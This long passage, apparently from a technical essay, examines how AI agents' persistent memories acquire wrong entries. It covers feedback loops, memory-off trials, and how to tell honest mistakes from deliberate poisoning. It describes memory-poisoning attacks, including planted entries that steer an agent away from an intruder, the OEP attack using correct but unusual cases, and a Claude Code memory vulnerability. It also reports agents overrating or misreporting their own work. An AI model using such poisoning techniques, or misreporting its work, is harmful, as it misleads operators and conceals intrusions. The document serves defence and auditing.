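Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, studied the opposite error, in which a correct belief comes to look false. If a model warns that a patient is likely to die, and doctors act on the warning and save the patient, the record then links dangerous symptoms to survival. In a simulation based on intensive-care records, the researchers let only 5 percent of the model's correct warnings prevent a death, then retrained the model repeatedly on the results. Averaged over the retrainings, its false alarms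 rose from 40 to 52 for every 100 patients who survived, with the model set to catch 90 percent of deaths throughout.

Marking the patients whose doctors had acted on a warning, or removing them from the data, undid some of the damage but didn't restore the false-alarm rate. Vaid and colleagues still want hospitals to track when and how doctors act on predictions, because without that information nobody can tell which records a model has influenced. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, a summary of the published version of the study, Vaid says the findings apply to predictive models in general.

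Preventive maintenance can hide the evidence for a correct causal belief. An agent might know that a database stops when its disk fills up, and delete old logs whenever the disk reaches 85 percent, so that the database never stops. The records will then show dozens of disk warnings with no outage after them, and a model that later summarises them could label the warning a false alarm. Unless each record says that the agent deleted the logs, the memory can lose a correct pattern because acting on it prevented the outages.

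Vaid and colleagues note that models which diagnose a patient's present condition avoid this problem, because treatment can't change what the patient already had. A restart can't change what had already slowed the checkout service either, but the agent's records of causes are still exposed to this problem because it often infers the cause from whether the fix worked, which is weak evidence. A hospital's diagnosis may instead come from a scan or a blood test.

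### Predictions that come true because someone acted on them

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves for a simple case that a model can do harm and still predict well. In its example, a cancer centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of the side effects, so it decides to treat those who a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly learns that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who were benefiting.

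A hypothetical example shows why the model still looks good. When the centre gives everyone radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the first group, but without it only 20% of the second group survive that long. The change therefore widens the survival gap from 20 to 40 percentage points, so the model separates the two groups better than before, even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

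The model had predicted 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and the actual figure was 20 percent, so comparing the two would at least show that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities match outcomes both before and after it starts to guide treatment, it has changed either no decisions or only decisions that didn't affect outcomes. But a mismatch can come from benefit as well as harm. If doctors give extra treatment to high-risk patients and it works, the model's predictions will be less accurate because more of those patients survive.

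A remediation agent can likewise bring about the result it expects. If it has recorded that rolling back a certain service rarely helps, it will try a rollback last. By then the outage may have corrupted data that a rollback can't repair, so late rollbacks rarely help. The memory entry accurately describes what happens under the agent's own policy, and only an early rollback could show that it's bad advice.

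The checkout case is less severe than the cancer example in one respect, because the evidence against the entry still exists as long as somebody keeps the database logs. Blaming the proxy doesn't make it defective, and the report job still runs on schedule, leaving its queries in those logs whether or not the agent reads them. In the cancer example, nobody can find out later whether a particular patient would have lived.

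### Counting crimes where the police already are

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) show mathematically how a decision about where to look distorts a count. They study software that sends police to areas with more recorded crime, and model it as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each area. Every day the program draws a ball at random, sends an officer to the area that matches its colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour.

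In their example, a visit to area A finds a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to area B finds one 11 percent of the time. If b is the share of balls that belong to B, the share of new balls that belong to B is:

0.11b / (0.11b + 0.10(1 − b))

When b is 60 percent, this gives 62 percent. The share of new balls always exceeds b, so b keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that it ends at 100 percent, which means the program eventually sends every patrol to B because of a one-point difference. If the two areas have the same crime rate, b settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start.

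Their correction is to draw a second ball after an officer finds a crime, and to record the crime only if the two colours differ. Crimes in B now enter the record with probability b × 0.11 × (1 − b), and crimes in A with probability (1 − b) × 0.10 × b. Both contain the factor b(1 − b), so B's share of new records is 0.11 / 0.21, or 52 percent, however the patrols are divided. On average, the program drops 90 percent of the crimes discovered in an area that gets 90 percent of the patrols. Weighting each crime by one divided by the area's share of patrols makes the same correction without discarding any crimes.

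Ensign and colleagues tested the correction with estimated drug-crime rates for two areas of Oakland, where the first should have received 56.7 percent of patrols. The urn model sent every patrol to that area without the correction, but settled near the right share with it. Crimes reported by residents also partly correct the error, because they are recorded regardless of where officers patrol. If these reports have the same weight as crimes the officers discover, the paper's formula gives the first area about 60 percent of patrols, which is much closer but still too high.

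An agent's search for causes can follow the same pattern. In a hypothetical set of 100 checkout incidents, the agent examined the proxy in 90 and found support for blaming it in 27. It examined the database in the other 10 and found support in 6. The proxy has the higher count, but the agent found support in only 30 percent of its proxy examinations, compared with 60 percent of its database examinations. An agent's memory should therefore store how often the agent examined each possible cause as well as how often it found support for it.

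With only ten examinations, the 60 percent has a margin of error of about 30 points either way. The comparison also fails if the agent examined the database only when something already pointed to it. If the agent never examines the database, there is nothing to weight, so correcting the count cannot replace examining it occasionally.

Diagnosis also differs from policing as Ensign and colleagues model it. They assume that both discovered and reported crimes match the true rates, and they warn that their solutions might not work otherwise. A remediation agent often violates this assumption, because a full pool can suggest that the proxy is defective when it's only a symptom of another problem. Correcting for how often the agent checks doesn't fix checks that give the wrong answer. The closest equivalent to a resident's report is a diagnosis from someone who doesn't use the agent's memory,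 such as the downstream engineer's report in the June 15 incident that the database repair hadn't helped.

### Aircraft parts that turn out to be sound

Airlines collect contrary evidence in a way that software operators could copy. When an aircraft shows a fault warning, mechanics often have to clear it before the next flight, so much of the equipment is built in units that they can swap quickly. They remove the unit they suspect, fit a spare, and release the aircraft if the warning has gone. Technicians then test the removed unit in a workshop and record "no fault found" if it passes.

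The airline therefore learns from one repair both whether the warning cleared and whether the removed unit was faulty. The warning can clear even if the unit was not faulty, for example because unplugging it cleaned a dirty connector or because the fault comes and goes by itself. A remediation agent that restarts a program normally learns only whether the warning cleared, because the restart destroys the state that a later test would need.

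A bench test can be wrong too, since some units fail only when cold or vibrating. In a hypothetical batch of 100 removed units, 60 are faulty and the bench test detects 80 percent of those. The workshop finds 48 faults and records "no fault found" for the other 52 units, of which 12 are actually faulty. Passing the test therefore lowers the probability that a unit is faulty from 60 to 23 percent, which is good evidence against the mechanic's diagnosis but doesn't disprove it.

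Serial numbers can settle some of the remaining cases. If the warning keeps appearing in one aircraft through three replacement units, and all three pass bench tests, the fault is probably in the wiring. If one unit triggers the warning in three aircraft but passes the bench test each time, the unit probably has a fault that the test can't reproduce. A file that recorded only "replaced unit, warning cleared" would show neither pattern.

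Some cloud systems, such as Kubernetes, allow a similar test. An engineer or an agent can change the labels on one copy of a program so that Kubernetes stops sending it traffic and starts a replacement, while the old copy keeps running. If that copy was the problem, checkout recovers as quickly as it would after a restart. The agent can then examine the old proxy. Its connections will become free as the slow queries finish if the proxy is sound, but will stay occupied even after the queries finish if it is failing to release them.

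The comparison with aircraft is limited because a unit on a bench is a separate object with known correct behaviour, while many software faults arise from the way several sound programs interact. Setting aside one copy of a program tests whether that copy is defective, but reveals little about a shared database. The copy also uses memory and may hold connections that other copies need, so the agent should limit how long it is kept. The separation of roles carries over best. The technicians who test a unit don't need to defend the decision to remove it.

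### Letting memory suggest a cause without closing the search

The simplest protection is to change when the agent reads its memory. It first looks at the current telemetry and writes down several possible causes, with a result that would count against each. It then reads the memory, which may add a cause or reorder the checks but may not remove anything. Riddell and colleagues recommend having agents consider several hypotheses early on, though they didn't test this. The Kiro team's agent reads its memory first, as does Azure's, which loads a summary of its memory before the conversation begins.

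Writing the list first adds a little time and token use to every incident. When the outage is severe and the remembered mitigation is quick and harmless, the agent can apply it immediately and write the list while the service recovers, which delays only the diagnosis. It must save the relevant state before applying the mitigation.

A recalled cause should be treated as a lead that needs a fresh test, as it is in Diviner, and the test should be one that the cause could fail. For checkout, the agent could look for idle connections or list the running queries, but confirming that the connection pool is full wouldn't count. The agent should test at least one rival cause even after the first result agrees with its memory, because that is when stopping early does harm.

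Notes that rule out a cause need the same treatment. "Ruled out Kafka partition imbalance" is much safer with the date, query and result, as in "on 3 March, message counts across partitions differed by less than 5 percent". The agent can then move that check later in its list instead of leaving it out. Repeating a check is often quick. If it takes one minute, the ruled-out cause is responsible for one incident in 20, and missing that cause adds 40 minutes to the outage, then skipping the check saves one minute but adds an average of two.

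An operator can also have the agent choose one extra check at random in each investigation. Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising patients' care is usually unethical, and Adam and colleagues expect that doctors would reject a model whose advice varied at random. A remediation agent, however, can randomise what it reads without changing what it does to the service. Somarouthu reports that 96.9 percent of the Kiro agent's tool calls were reads. Most extra reads take seconds, though a heavy query could slow a struggling database. Random checks also give the operator an unbiased estimate of how often each rival cause is present, which the checks the agent chooses can't.

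### Running some investigations without the memory

All of these rules leave the memory visible for at least part of the investigation. To find out what the memory changes, the operator has to withhold it from some randomly chosen investigations and compare their results with the rest. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the same kind of memory-off comparison for medical models. They suggest giving some randomly chosen care-givers access to the model, withholding it from others, and comparing how their patients fare.

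In an invented trial, the operator withholds the memory from a random tenth of 400 checkout investigations. The agent blames the proxy in 252 of the 360 investigations with memory, or 70 percent, and in 16 of the 40 without, or 40 percent. The difference is 30 percentage points. Its 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 360 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 40) = 0.16

The true effect of the memory on how often the agent blames the proxy is therefore probably between 14 and 46 percentage points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. With about 120 investigations in that group and 360 in the larger one, the margin of error would shrink to 10 points.

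Because chance decided which investigations had the memory, the result is good evidence that the memory makes the agent blame the proxy more often, but it doesn't show that the memory is wrong. If the proxy causes 70 percent of these slowdowns, the memory may be helping the agent identify a cause it would otherwise tend to miss. If the proxy causes 30 percent, the memory is making the diagnoses much worse. Even if the agent blamed the proxy in the right share of incidents, it could still be choosing the wrong ones. The operator needs to know the true cause of at least a sample of incidents from each group, established by a stronger test than recovery and preferably by someone who doesn't know which group an incident came from.

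The margin also assumes that the investigations are independent. If checkout alerts arrive in bursts of four that share a cause, the trial has about 90 independent events with memory and 10 without. The margin then grows to 32 points, and the difference could be zero. The operator should assign each whole burst to one group, much as van Amsterdam and colleagues would assign care-givers instead of individual patients. The margin should then be calculated from the number of bursts.

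Withholding the memory from a live investigation can lengthen an outage. The Self-Defining Operator resolved recurring faults in about half the time when it had its memory, and users would lose that benefit in the tenth of incidents where the memory is withheld. A shadow run avoids this by letting the live agent use its memory while a second, read-only copy investigates the same incident without it. The high share of reads in the Kiro agent's work suggests that a shadow copy could do most of an investigation.

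Shadow runs also give more information per incident, because each one produces two verdicts. In this invented example, the operator shadows 100 incidents:

| | Without memory: blames the proxy | Without memory: blames something else |
|---|---|---|
| With memory: blames the proxy | 38 | 32 |
| With memory: blames something else | 2 | 28 |

The totals are again 70 and 40 percent, but with only 100 incidents the margin of error is now about 10 points. Even two identical copies would disagree sometimes, since a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. But chance should split those disagreements about evenly between the two directions, and here the split is 32 to 2. These 34 disagreements are also the best incidents for an engineer to examine, because the agent must have missed the cause or named only part of it in at least one of the two runs. The 38 incidents in which the agent blames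 the proxy in both runs deserve a few spot checks too, because a full pool could mislead an agent with or without a memory.

The live agent's actions change the telemetry that a shadow copy sees. If the live agent restarts the proxy after three minutes, the shadow loses the open connections it could have examined, and it also sees the recovery. To keep the comparison fair, the operator can save the state before the first action and have the shadow work from that, or judge both copies on the diagnoses they had reached before that action. The shadow also can't test its own fix, so the comparison can't show which agent would have restored service sooner, only how well each diagnosed the incident.

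The shadow's memory also has to be fully off. An agent may carry the same claim in a summary file, a playbook or its standing instructions, and if the operator disables only the search over past incidents, the two copies will agree because both still have the claim. The shadow's diagnoses should be recorded with a note that it reached them without memory. If the live agent can retrieve them later, it will have diagnoses of the checkout slowdown that the proxy entry did not influence.

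## Telling planted entries from honest mistakes

A memory-off comparison can show that the proxy entry makes the checkout agent's diagnoses worse, but not how the entry got into the memory. The agent may have written it after misreading an incident, or somebody may have planted it. The wording could be identical in both cases, but the operator would respond to an honest mistake by changing how the agent writes its records, and to a planted entry by calling in the security team.

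An honest error is a wrong entry that the agent wrote from real events, without anyone trying to mislead it. Poisoning is when someone deliberately plants misleading entries in the agent's memory, or plants misleading evidence that leads the agent to write them itself. For example, an agent may record a false log line from its telemetry as if it were true, which can have the same effect as a planted entry.

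### How both kinds spread

Both kinds of error grow through reuse, as Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, point out, but only honest errors start inside the agent. They studied agents that store a score with each piece of work. When nobody knows the right answer, a model assigns the score, often the same model that did the work, and wrong work tends to score too high. Some agents also favour high-scoring records when they search. In the paper's model of such a search, the chance of retrieving a record is proportional to:

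e^(Q/T)

where Q is the record's score, from 0 to 1, and T sets how strongly the search favours high scores (a lower T favours them more).

In an invented memory of 100 records, 10 are wrong and T is 0.4. If the correct records score 1 and the wrong ones score 0, the wrong ones make up 0.9 percent of what the agent retrieves. If the wrong ones score 0.8, their share rises sevenfold to 6.3 percent. The result is the same whether the agent overrated its own mistake or an attacker obtained a good score for a planted record. A search that ignores scores removes this advantage, but Asadolahi and colleagues show that an inflated score can still do harm if the agent sees it and trusts the record more.

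A planted entry can also lead the agent to write honest entries. If the agent follows a planted entry about the proxy and restarts the proxy just as the report job ends, it will accurately record a restart followed by a recovery. This new entry is a descendant of the planted one, meaning that it records work the planted entry influenced. After a few months, the planted entry may have a dozen descendants, each of which looks like an ordinary honest mistake.

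### What an operator can observe

Intent is the defining difference, but no log records it, so an operator has to infer it from other evidence.

One clue to whether an entry was planted is what happens after the operator removes it. An honest mistake can return because its source often persists. The report job will mislead the checkout agent again the next time it runs, and a writing instruction that turns coincidences into causes will do so for every service. But these sources don't change in response to the removal, whereas an attacker who still has access can plant a replacement, worded differently to get past the check that caught the first entry.

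The harm can also appear long after an entry is planted. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which planted content has no effect for days, until an unrelated conversation triggers it. An operator who examined only that later conversation would miss the source.

Honest mistakes cluster around whatever misled the agent, such as a particular symptom, missing measurement or writing instruction. Planted entries are more likely to come from the same account or document, or to appear within a short period. Several may also serve the same purpose, such as recommending a particular action or steering the agent away from a particular system.

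A shared action is weak evidence of planting by itself, though, because honest mistakes could easily leave a memory with fifty wrong entries that all recommend a restart. The pattern is more suspicious when the action would help an attacker, for example by loosening access controls or turning off logging.

The easiest check is whether the incident took place, since an honest entry normally describes a real incident and a planted one may not. This check can mislead, because models sometimes misreport their own work, as in Dixit and colleagues' logs, and an attacker can plant experiences that are correct.

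### Planted experiences that are correct

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, tested an attack in which every planted case was correct. The attacker had only an ordinary user's access and supplied unusual cases in which an unusual method gave the right answer. The agents wrote general rules from these cases and then applied the method to ordinary problems, where it usually fails.

A simple agent running GPT-4o answered 83 percent of a set of maths problems correctly without a memory, 91 percent when it learned from normal experience, and 40 percent after the attack. The newer GPT-5.4, in an agent called OpenClaw, fell from 99 to 29 percent on maths but only from 93 to 69 percent on medical questions. In a test where agents called software tools, the attack still succeeded 72 percent of the time after 50 further normal requests.

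The researchers then added an auditor, a model that screened inputs and memories for harmful content, factual errors and faulty logic. It cut the success rates of four other attacks to below 15 percent, but the rate for the attack that used correct cases fell only from 59 to 40 percent. Those cases contained little for the auditor to flag, because the agent's mistake was applying them too widely.

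Agents make the same mistake without an attacker, as Zhang and colleagues' models did when they rewrote lessons drawn from correct solutions. An operator can't tell poisoning from honest error in this kind of entry by checking whether the events happened. They would have to find out who supplied the cases and why so many of them were unusual.

Honest over-generalisation is probably weaker than the attack, however. When Wang, Lou and colleagues supplied the correct cases without the attacker's framing, the success rate was only 10 to 18 percent across the three kinds of task. It was also low when most of the cases the agent summarised were normal. An agent that writes its rules from a mix of ordinary and unusual incidents therefore has some protection, whether or not anyone is trying to mislead it.

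The paper proposes two defences. Before turning an experience into a general rule, the agent could search for varied cases that might contradict the rule, or independent agents could debate it. Both defences would apply equally to honest mistakes. OpsHarness already does something similar when it tries a proposed edit on other past incidents.

### Models that ignored a planted order but followed their own lessons

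Nakayashiki's study of chance outcomes also included sessions in which the memory item was a planted order to use the worse tool first on every run, with no reason given. Each model gave 1,024 answers with this order in its memory. Kimi K3 never chose the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 chose it four times. But both models chose it in more than a tenth of runs when they read a lesson they had written themselves after the better tool failed by chance.

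A model that resists poisoning may still be misled by honest mistakes. An operator who had tested these two models only with planted orders would have wrongly concluded that their memory was safe.

Four other models were susceptible to both, but to different degrees. The order raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of choosing the worse tool by 55 percentage points, while its own lesson after a chance failure raised the rate by 12.5. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the lesson raised the rate by 28 points and the order by 21. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because those for the order average four situations and those for the lesson cover only one, but neither effect would have predicted the other well.

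These comparisons were exploratory, and an unexplained order is a crude form of poisoning. A careful attacker would give a reason, which might well have worked on Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7. Nakayashiki identifies no mechanism, but it seems plausible that a model is more likely to follow advice that comes with an explanation and a recent failure. Operators need to test agents with wrong lessons from real incidents as well as planted instructions.

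### Which problem each defence addresses

Most published guidance on wrong memories is about attackers. OWASP (2025), a software security non-profit, lists memory and context poisoning among the ten most critical risks for AI agents.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found in Anthropic's Claude Code. After a developer approved a routine installation, malicious content in a software project could reach the agent's persistent memory and influence its work in other projects, even after a reboot. Anthropic closed that route by no longer placing users' memories among the agent's most trusted instructions.

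A longer guide, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), comes closer to covering honest mistakes. It lists memory poisoning separately from "cascading hallucinations", in which an agent produces false information and its memory then reinforces it. But all four example scenarios for cascading hallucinations begin with an attacker, so a team that rehearsed only those would never practise for false beliefs that come from an agent's own mistakes.

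OWASP also offers Agent Memory Guard, a program that screens everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory. Microsoft has similar checks in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. The table shows how individual defences affect an honest and a planted version of the proxy entry.

| Defence | Source | Honest proxy entry | Planted proxy entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for embedded instructions | OWASP, Microsoft | Passes, because it contains none | Passes unless it contains one |
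| Digital fingerprint of protected entries | OWASP | Passes, because nobody changed it | Passes unless somebody changed it after the agent saved it |
| Authentication for access to the memory | OWASP | Passes, because the agent had permission | Fails if an outsider wrote it, but passes if misleading material led the agent to write it |
| Log of memory updates | Microsoft | Passes, but the log can lead back to the incident | Passes, but the log can lead back to the writer |
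| Second source before a critical decision | OWASP | Fails if the source doesn't share the agent's mistake | Fails if the attacker doesn't control the source |

The first three defences address only poisoning. An honest mistake would still have a matching fingerprint, for instance, because the fingerprint shows only that the entry hasn't changed since the agent wrote it. The log helps an investigator with both poisoning and honest mistakes, and a second source can detect both.

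*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses honest mistakes, including accidental successes and outdated records. After each task, a verifier model scores the agent's work from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence is consistent, whether the actions were valid, and whether the experience would generalise. MemGuard rescales the scores to 0–1 and averages them. It makes an entry active only if the average is at least 0.70 and a separate confidence score is at least 0.60. It rejects other entries, holds them as provisional or stores them as warnings.

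MemGuard then keeps the scores with the entry and uses them when it retrieves, merges or archives records. Across 16 combinations of models and benchmarks, its success rates were 1.1 to 6.4 percentage points higher than those of a system that used the verifier only as an entry filter and then discarded the scores. The gap was largest for Qwen-3.5-Plus on website tasks, where the agent succeeded 44.2 percent of the time without a memory, 52.0 percent with the entry filter alone and 58.4 percent with MemGuard.

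The checkout entry would probably still get in. The verifier has only the evidence the agent had, which is a full connection pool, a valid restart and a recovery. Suppose it gives 5 for completion, 5 for valid actions, 4 for evidence and 3 for generality. These scores are rescaled to 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and their average of 0.81 is well above the threshold. MemGuard also ranks an entry higher after successful reuse, so each restart that happened to coincide with the end of the report job would move the entry up.

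The researchers corrupted 30 percent of the verifier's labels to test what happens when it is wrong, and MemGuard lost less accuracy than the one-time filter. They warn that this does not guarantee protection against systematic or adversarial errors. A planted entry designed to deceive the verifier would be adversarial. The checkout entry is an honest mistake but a systematic one, because the report job would mislead the verifier in the same way every time. The test is therefore reassuring about occasional chance errors, but it provides little evidence about either version of the proxy entry.

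Asadolahi and colleagues prove that a check can correct inflated scores only if it tracks the truth and its errors don't follow the agent's own. Using a stronger model as the judge isn't necessarily enough. In the memories they examined, stronger judges were more accurate, but their errors still correlated with the original bias. Evidence from a different kind of source, such as a test that runs the code, is more promising.

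On a benchmark for writing database queries, an agent with no memory got 52.4 percent right, and one that graded its own memory got 54.0 percent. A version that lowered suspect scores, without access to the right answers, got 56.9 percent. The database's query log could provide independent evidence for checking the honest proxy entry. Evidence for checking a planted entry must also come from somewhere the attacker can't change.

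### Triage for a suspicious entry

The operator should first stop the agent from retrieving the entry, but keep a copy and its full history as evidence. The investigation then has four steps.

1. Trace the author and the evidence. Use the memory's write log, since an attacker can put any name in the entry itself. An edit by a person isn't suspicious in itself, because several products let engineers correct the memory. If the agent wrote the entry, find out which tickets, documents, messages and older entries it had read, and follow any older entry back to its own source.
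2. Replay the evidence. Open the saved query results or run the queries again, and ask separately whether the events happened and whether they support the stated cause. Compare them with at least one source that the writer couldn't have altered.
3. Look for siblings, which are other entries with the same author, source material, writing instruction, time or recommended action. What they share often shows where the problem started.
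4. Choose the response. If the problem started with an account or with material from outside, bring in the security team. If it started with the way the agent turns incidents into records, repair the writing step.

The first step depends on the provenance the system recorded when it wrote the entry: its author, its evidence and the earlier entries in view at the time. Microsoft recommends that security teams keep clear records of what changed in a memory, when, why and from where. A source label can't replace these records, because such labels help only when they correspond to the truth.

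No single sign is enough to identify a planted entry when such entries are rare. Suppose, in a made-up example, that 5 of a memory's 1,000 wrong entries are planted. The evidence is missing for 80 percent of the planted entries. It is also missing for 4 percent of the honest mistakes, because a log expired or the model misreported a query. Then 4 planted entries and about 40 honest mistakes lack evidence, so an entry that lacks evidence has only about a 9 percent chance of being planted.

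Suppose also that the write log lists an unexpected author for 70 percent of the planted entries and 0.5 percent of the honest ones. If the two signs are independent, about 2.8 planted entries and 0.2 honest ones will have both. An entry with both signs then has a 93 percent chance of being planted.

### Two versions of the checkout entry

In both versions of this invented case, the entry reads "exhausted database connections; restart the proxy". In the planted version, an intruder is copying customer records with heavy queries that slow the database. The intruder wants the agent to keep blaming the proxy, so that it never lists the running queries.

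| Step | Honest version | Planted version |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The agent, at 14:42, after thirty quiet minutes | An account that belongs to a reporting tool and had never written to the memory before |
| Evidence | The logs show the alert, the full pool, the restart and the recovery. Nothing in them rules out the database. | The entry describes a slowdown on a Sunday when no checkout alert fired. |
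| Siblings | The agent credited a restart in the same way for three other services. | The same account wrote four more entries within an hour, all leading the agent away from the database. |
| Response | Repair the writing step | Security response |

If the entry was an honest mistake, nobody's access needs to change. The operator marks the cause as unconfirmed and rewrites the instruction so that the agent must list rival causes and what it didn't examine. The entries for the other three services need the same review, because the same instruction produced them. The operator can then check whether the new instruction would have prevented the error by having the agent write up some past incidents again, including ones with known causes.

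In the planted version, the security team revokes the account's write access, preserves the logs and finds out what else the account did, because rewriting the agent's instructions wouldn't stop the intruder. The team should also look closely at the database. All five entries steer the agent away from it, which suggests that somebody didn't want the agent to look there.

A planted entry is harder to recognise if the operator starts from a later entry based on it. Suppose the agent has since followed the planted entry in three real slowdowns and recorded each one. The write log shows that the agent wrote all three records, and the evidence for each checks out. Only the list of earlier entries the agent had in view links them to the planted entry. If the system didn't save that list, the operator would probably conclude that the agent had made an honest mistake three times.

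A third possibility is that the agent wrote an accurate entry based on correct but unusual cases from one user, as in the *OEP* experiments. The trace then shows that the agent wrote the entry, the evidence is correct, and the sibling entries share a single outside source. The user may be an attacker or may have an unusual system. Either way, the agent left out the conditions under which the lesson applies, so the operator can fix the writing step immediately while the security team investigates the user.

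The same approach makes sense whenever the trace is inconclusive. The entry is wrong whoever wrote it, so the repair doesn't have to wait until we know whether it was planted. The security check shouldn't wait either, because an attacker may still have access.

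## Auditing what the agent has learned

An audit looks for wrong entries before anyone has a reason to doubt them. Triage starts only once somebody suspects an entry, so it would miss the checkout agent's proxy entry, which doesn't look suspicious. The auditor lists the entries the agent has learned, ranks them by the damage they could do, re-examines some of them against the original evidence and records a verdict.

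### Listing and ranking the patterns

The list should contain patterns instead of records, because many records can share one pattern. After restarting the checkout proxy thirty times, the agent may have stored thirty episodes, a line in a summary file and a playbook step, all containing the same claim. The same cause can also appear under several names, so the auditor should group records by blamed component and recommended action as well as by wording.

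A simple ranking multiplies use by harm:

exposure = uses per month × average harm per use if the pattern is wrong

The figures below are invented, with harm in minutes of degraded service.

| Pattern | Uses per month | Harm per use if wrong | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk warning on the order database: ignore, false alarm | 3 | 90 | 270 |
| Slow checkout, full connection pool: restart the proxy | 12 | 15 | 180 |
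| Payment errors after a release: roll it back | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Main database unreachable: switch to the copy | 0 | 600 | 0 |

The disk warning comes first although the agent uses it a quarter as often as the proxy pattern. The last pattern scores zero only because the main database hasn't failed recently. If the copy is out of date, switching to it could lose orders, so the auditor should check every pattern whose action can destroy data, whatever its score.

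Retrieval logs can undercount use, because they leave out any summary file that loads automatically at the start of a conversation.

### How many entries to check

Suppose the agent has 2,000 entries, and the auditor checks 60 at random and finds no errors. If a share p of all entries is wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones is:

(1 − p)⁶⁰

If 4.9 percent of the entries are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 5 percent chance of containing no errors. A sample with no errors is therefore still consistent with an error rate of about 5 percent, or nearly 100 wrong entries. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 checks without an error. If 3 of the 60 were wrong, the true rate could be from about 1 to 14 percent.

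The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong entry. If the auditor catches 70 percent of them, 60 clean checks show only that the error rate is below about 7 percent.

A random sample of entries can easily miss the few that drive most decisions. If 20 of the 2,000 entries account for 60 percent of retrievals, a random sample of 60 entries has a 54 percent chance of including none of the 20. The auditor can instead draw 60 retrievals at random from the log and check the entry each one returned. This would cover about 17 of the 20, and finding no errors would mean that at most about 5 percent of retrievals return a wrong entry. But sampling retrievals would miss most of the rarely used entries, so an audit needs both samples.

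Sampling should also cover each kind of incident, because an average can hide complete failure on one kind. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on recorded faults in two applications. In the larger one, GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 88 percent of the easy faults and 89 percent of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones. The hard faults were performance faults, in which services slow down while appearing healthy, much like the checkout incident.

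### Scores the agent gives itself

Having the agent review its own work is the cheapest way to audit it, but agents approve too much of what they produce. *EGSS* (2026) examined 500 attempts to repair software. In 440 of them, the agent wrote and ran its own tests, and 157 of those (35.7 percent) still ended with a wrong fix. Asadolahi and colleagues had models answer factual questions and then grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31 percent of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41 percent, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54 percent.

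In a memory, a generous grade also affects later work. Asadolahi and colleagues define a record's influence as its chance of retrieval multiplied by how much the agent trusts it once retrieved. Suppose a memory has W wrong records and R correct ones. The correct ones score 1, and the wrong ones score b when they should score 0. If the search favours high scores, the inflated grades multiply the wrong records' share of retrievals by:

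e^(b/T) × (W + R·e^(1/T)) / (W·e^(b/T) + R·e^(1/T))

As before, a lower T means a stronger preference for high scores. With 10 wrong records, 90 correct ones, b = 0.8 and T = 0.4, the result is 7, which is the sevenfold rise in the earlier example.

Trust adds a second factor, τ(b)/τ(0), where τ is the weight the agent gives a record with a given score. If the agent follows 20 percent of the records it sees with a score of 0 and 60 percent of those with a score of 0.8, this factor is 3. The two factors multiply, so the wrong records have 21 times the influence they would have with honest grades. If the search ignores scores but the agent can still see them, the wrong records have three times the influence.

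Asadolahi and colleagues looked for the trust effect in an agent that writes database queries. The agent retrieved past records by similarity alone but saw each one's grade. It failed on 32 percent of questions when none of the retrieved records was wrong but marked correct, and on 61 percent when all of them were. Failures also rose within each level of difficulty. But similar questions are probably hard for the same reasons, so trust may explain only part of the increase.

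Forty-two percent of the records that this agent had marked correct were wrong. A calculation that ignored the effect of old records on new work predicted 28 percent, and one that included that effect predicted 45 percent.

### Why a stronger grader may not be enough

A better model can check the records, but its mistakes must differ from the agent's. If the agent and the checker each miss 30 percent of wrong entries, 9 percent get past both when their misses are independent, compared with 30 percent when they miss the same ones.

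Asadolahi and colleagues express this requirement by splitting the checker's error into two parts:

checker's error = β × agent's error + unrelated error

Here β measures how far the checker repeats the agent's mistakes. The best possible adjustment towards the checker's scores can remove at most this share of the variance (the spread) in the agent's errors:

(1 − β)² / ((1 − β)² + v)

where v is the variance of the unrelated error divided by that of the agent's errors. If v is 0.5, a fully independent checker (β = 0) can remove 67 percent. A checker with β = 0.8 can remove only 7 percent, and one with β = 1 can't remove any.

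The researchers then tried several checkers on Claude Haiku 4.5's graded answers. In the table, a good checker's first figure is near 0 and its second is near 1. The last column shows how much the correlation between the stored scores and the truth changed from its initial 0.22.

| Checker | Correlation of its errors with the agent's | Correlation of its verdicts with the truth | Change in stored scores |
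|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, asked repeatedly | −0.03 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Same model as an adversarial judge | 0.36 | 0.22 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Checker that looks up outside evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | +0.59 |

The GPT models' errors were not independent, even though the models came from a different company. When all three agreed, they were right only 21 percent of the time.

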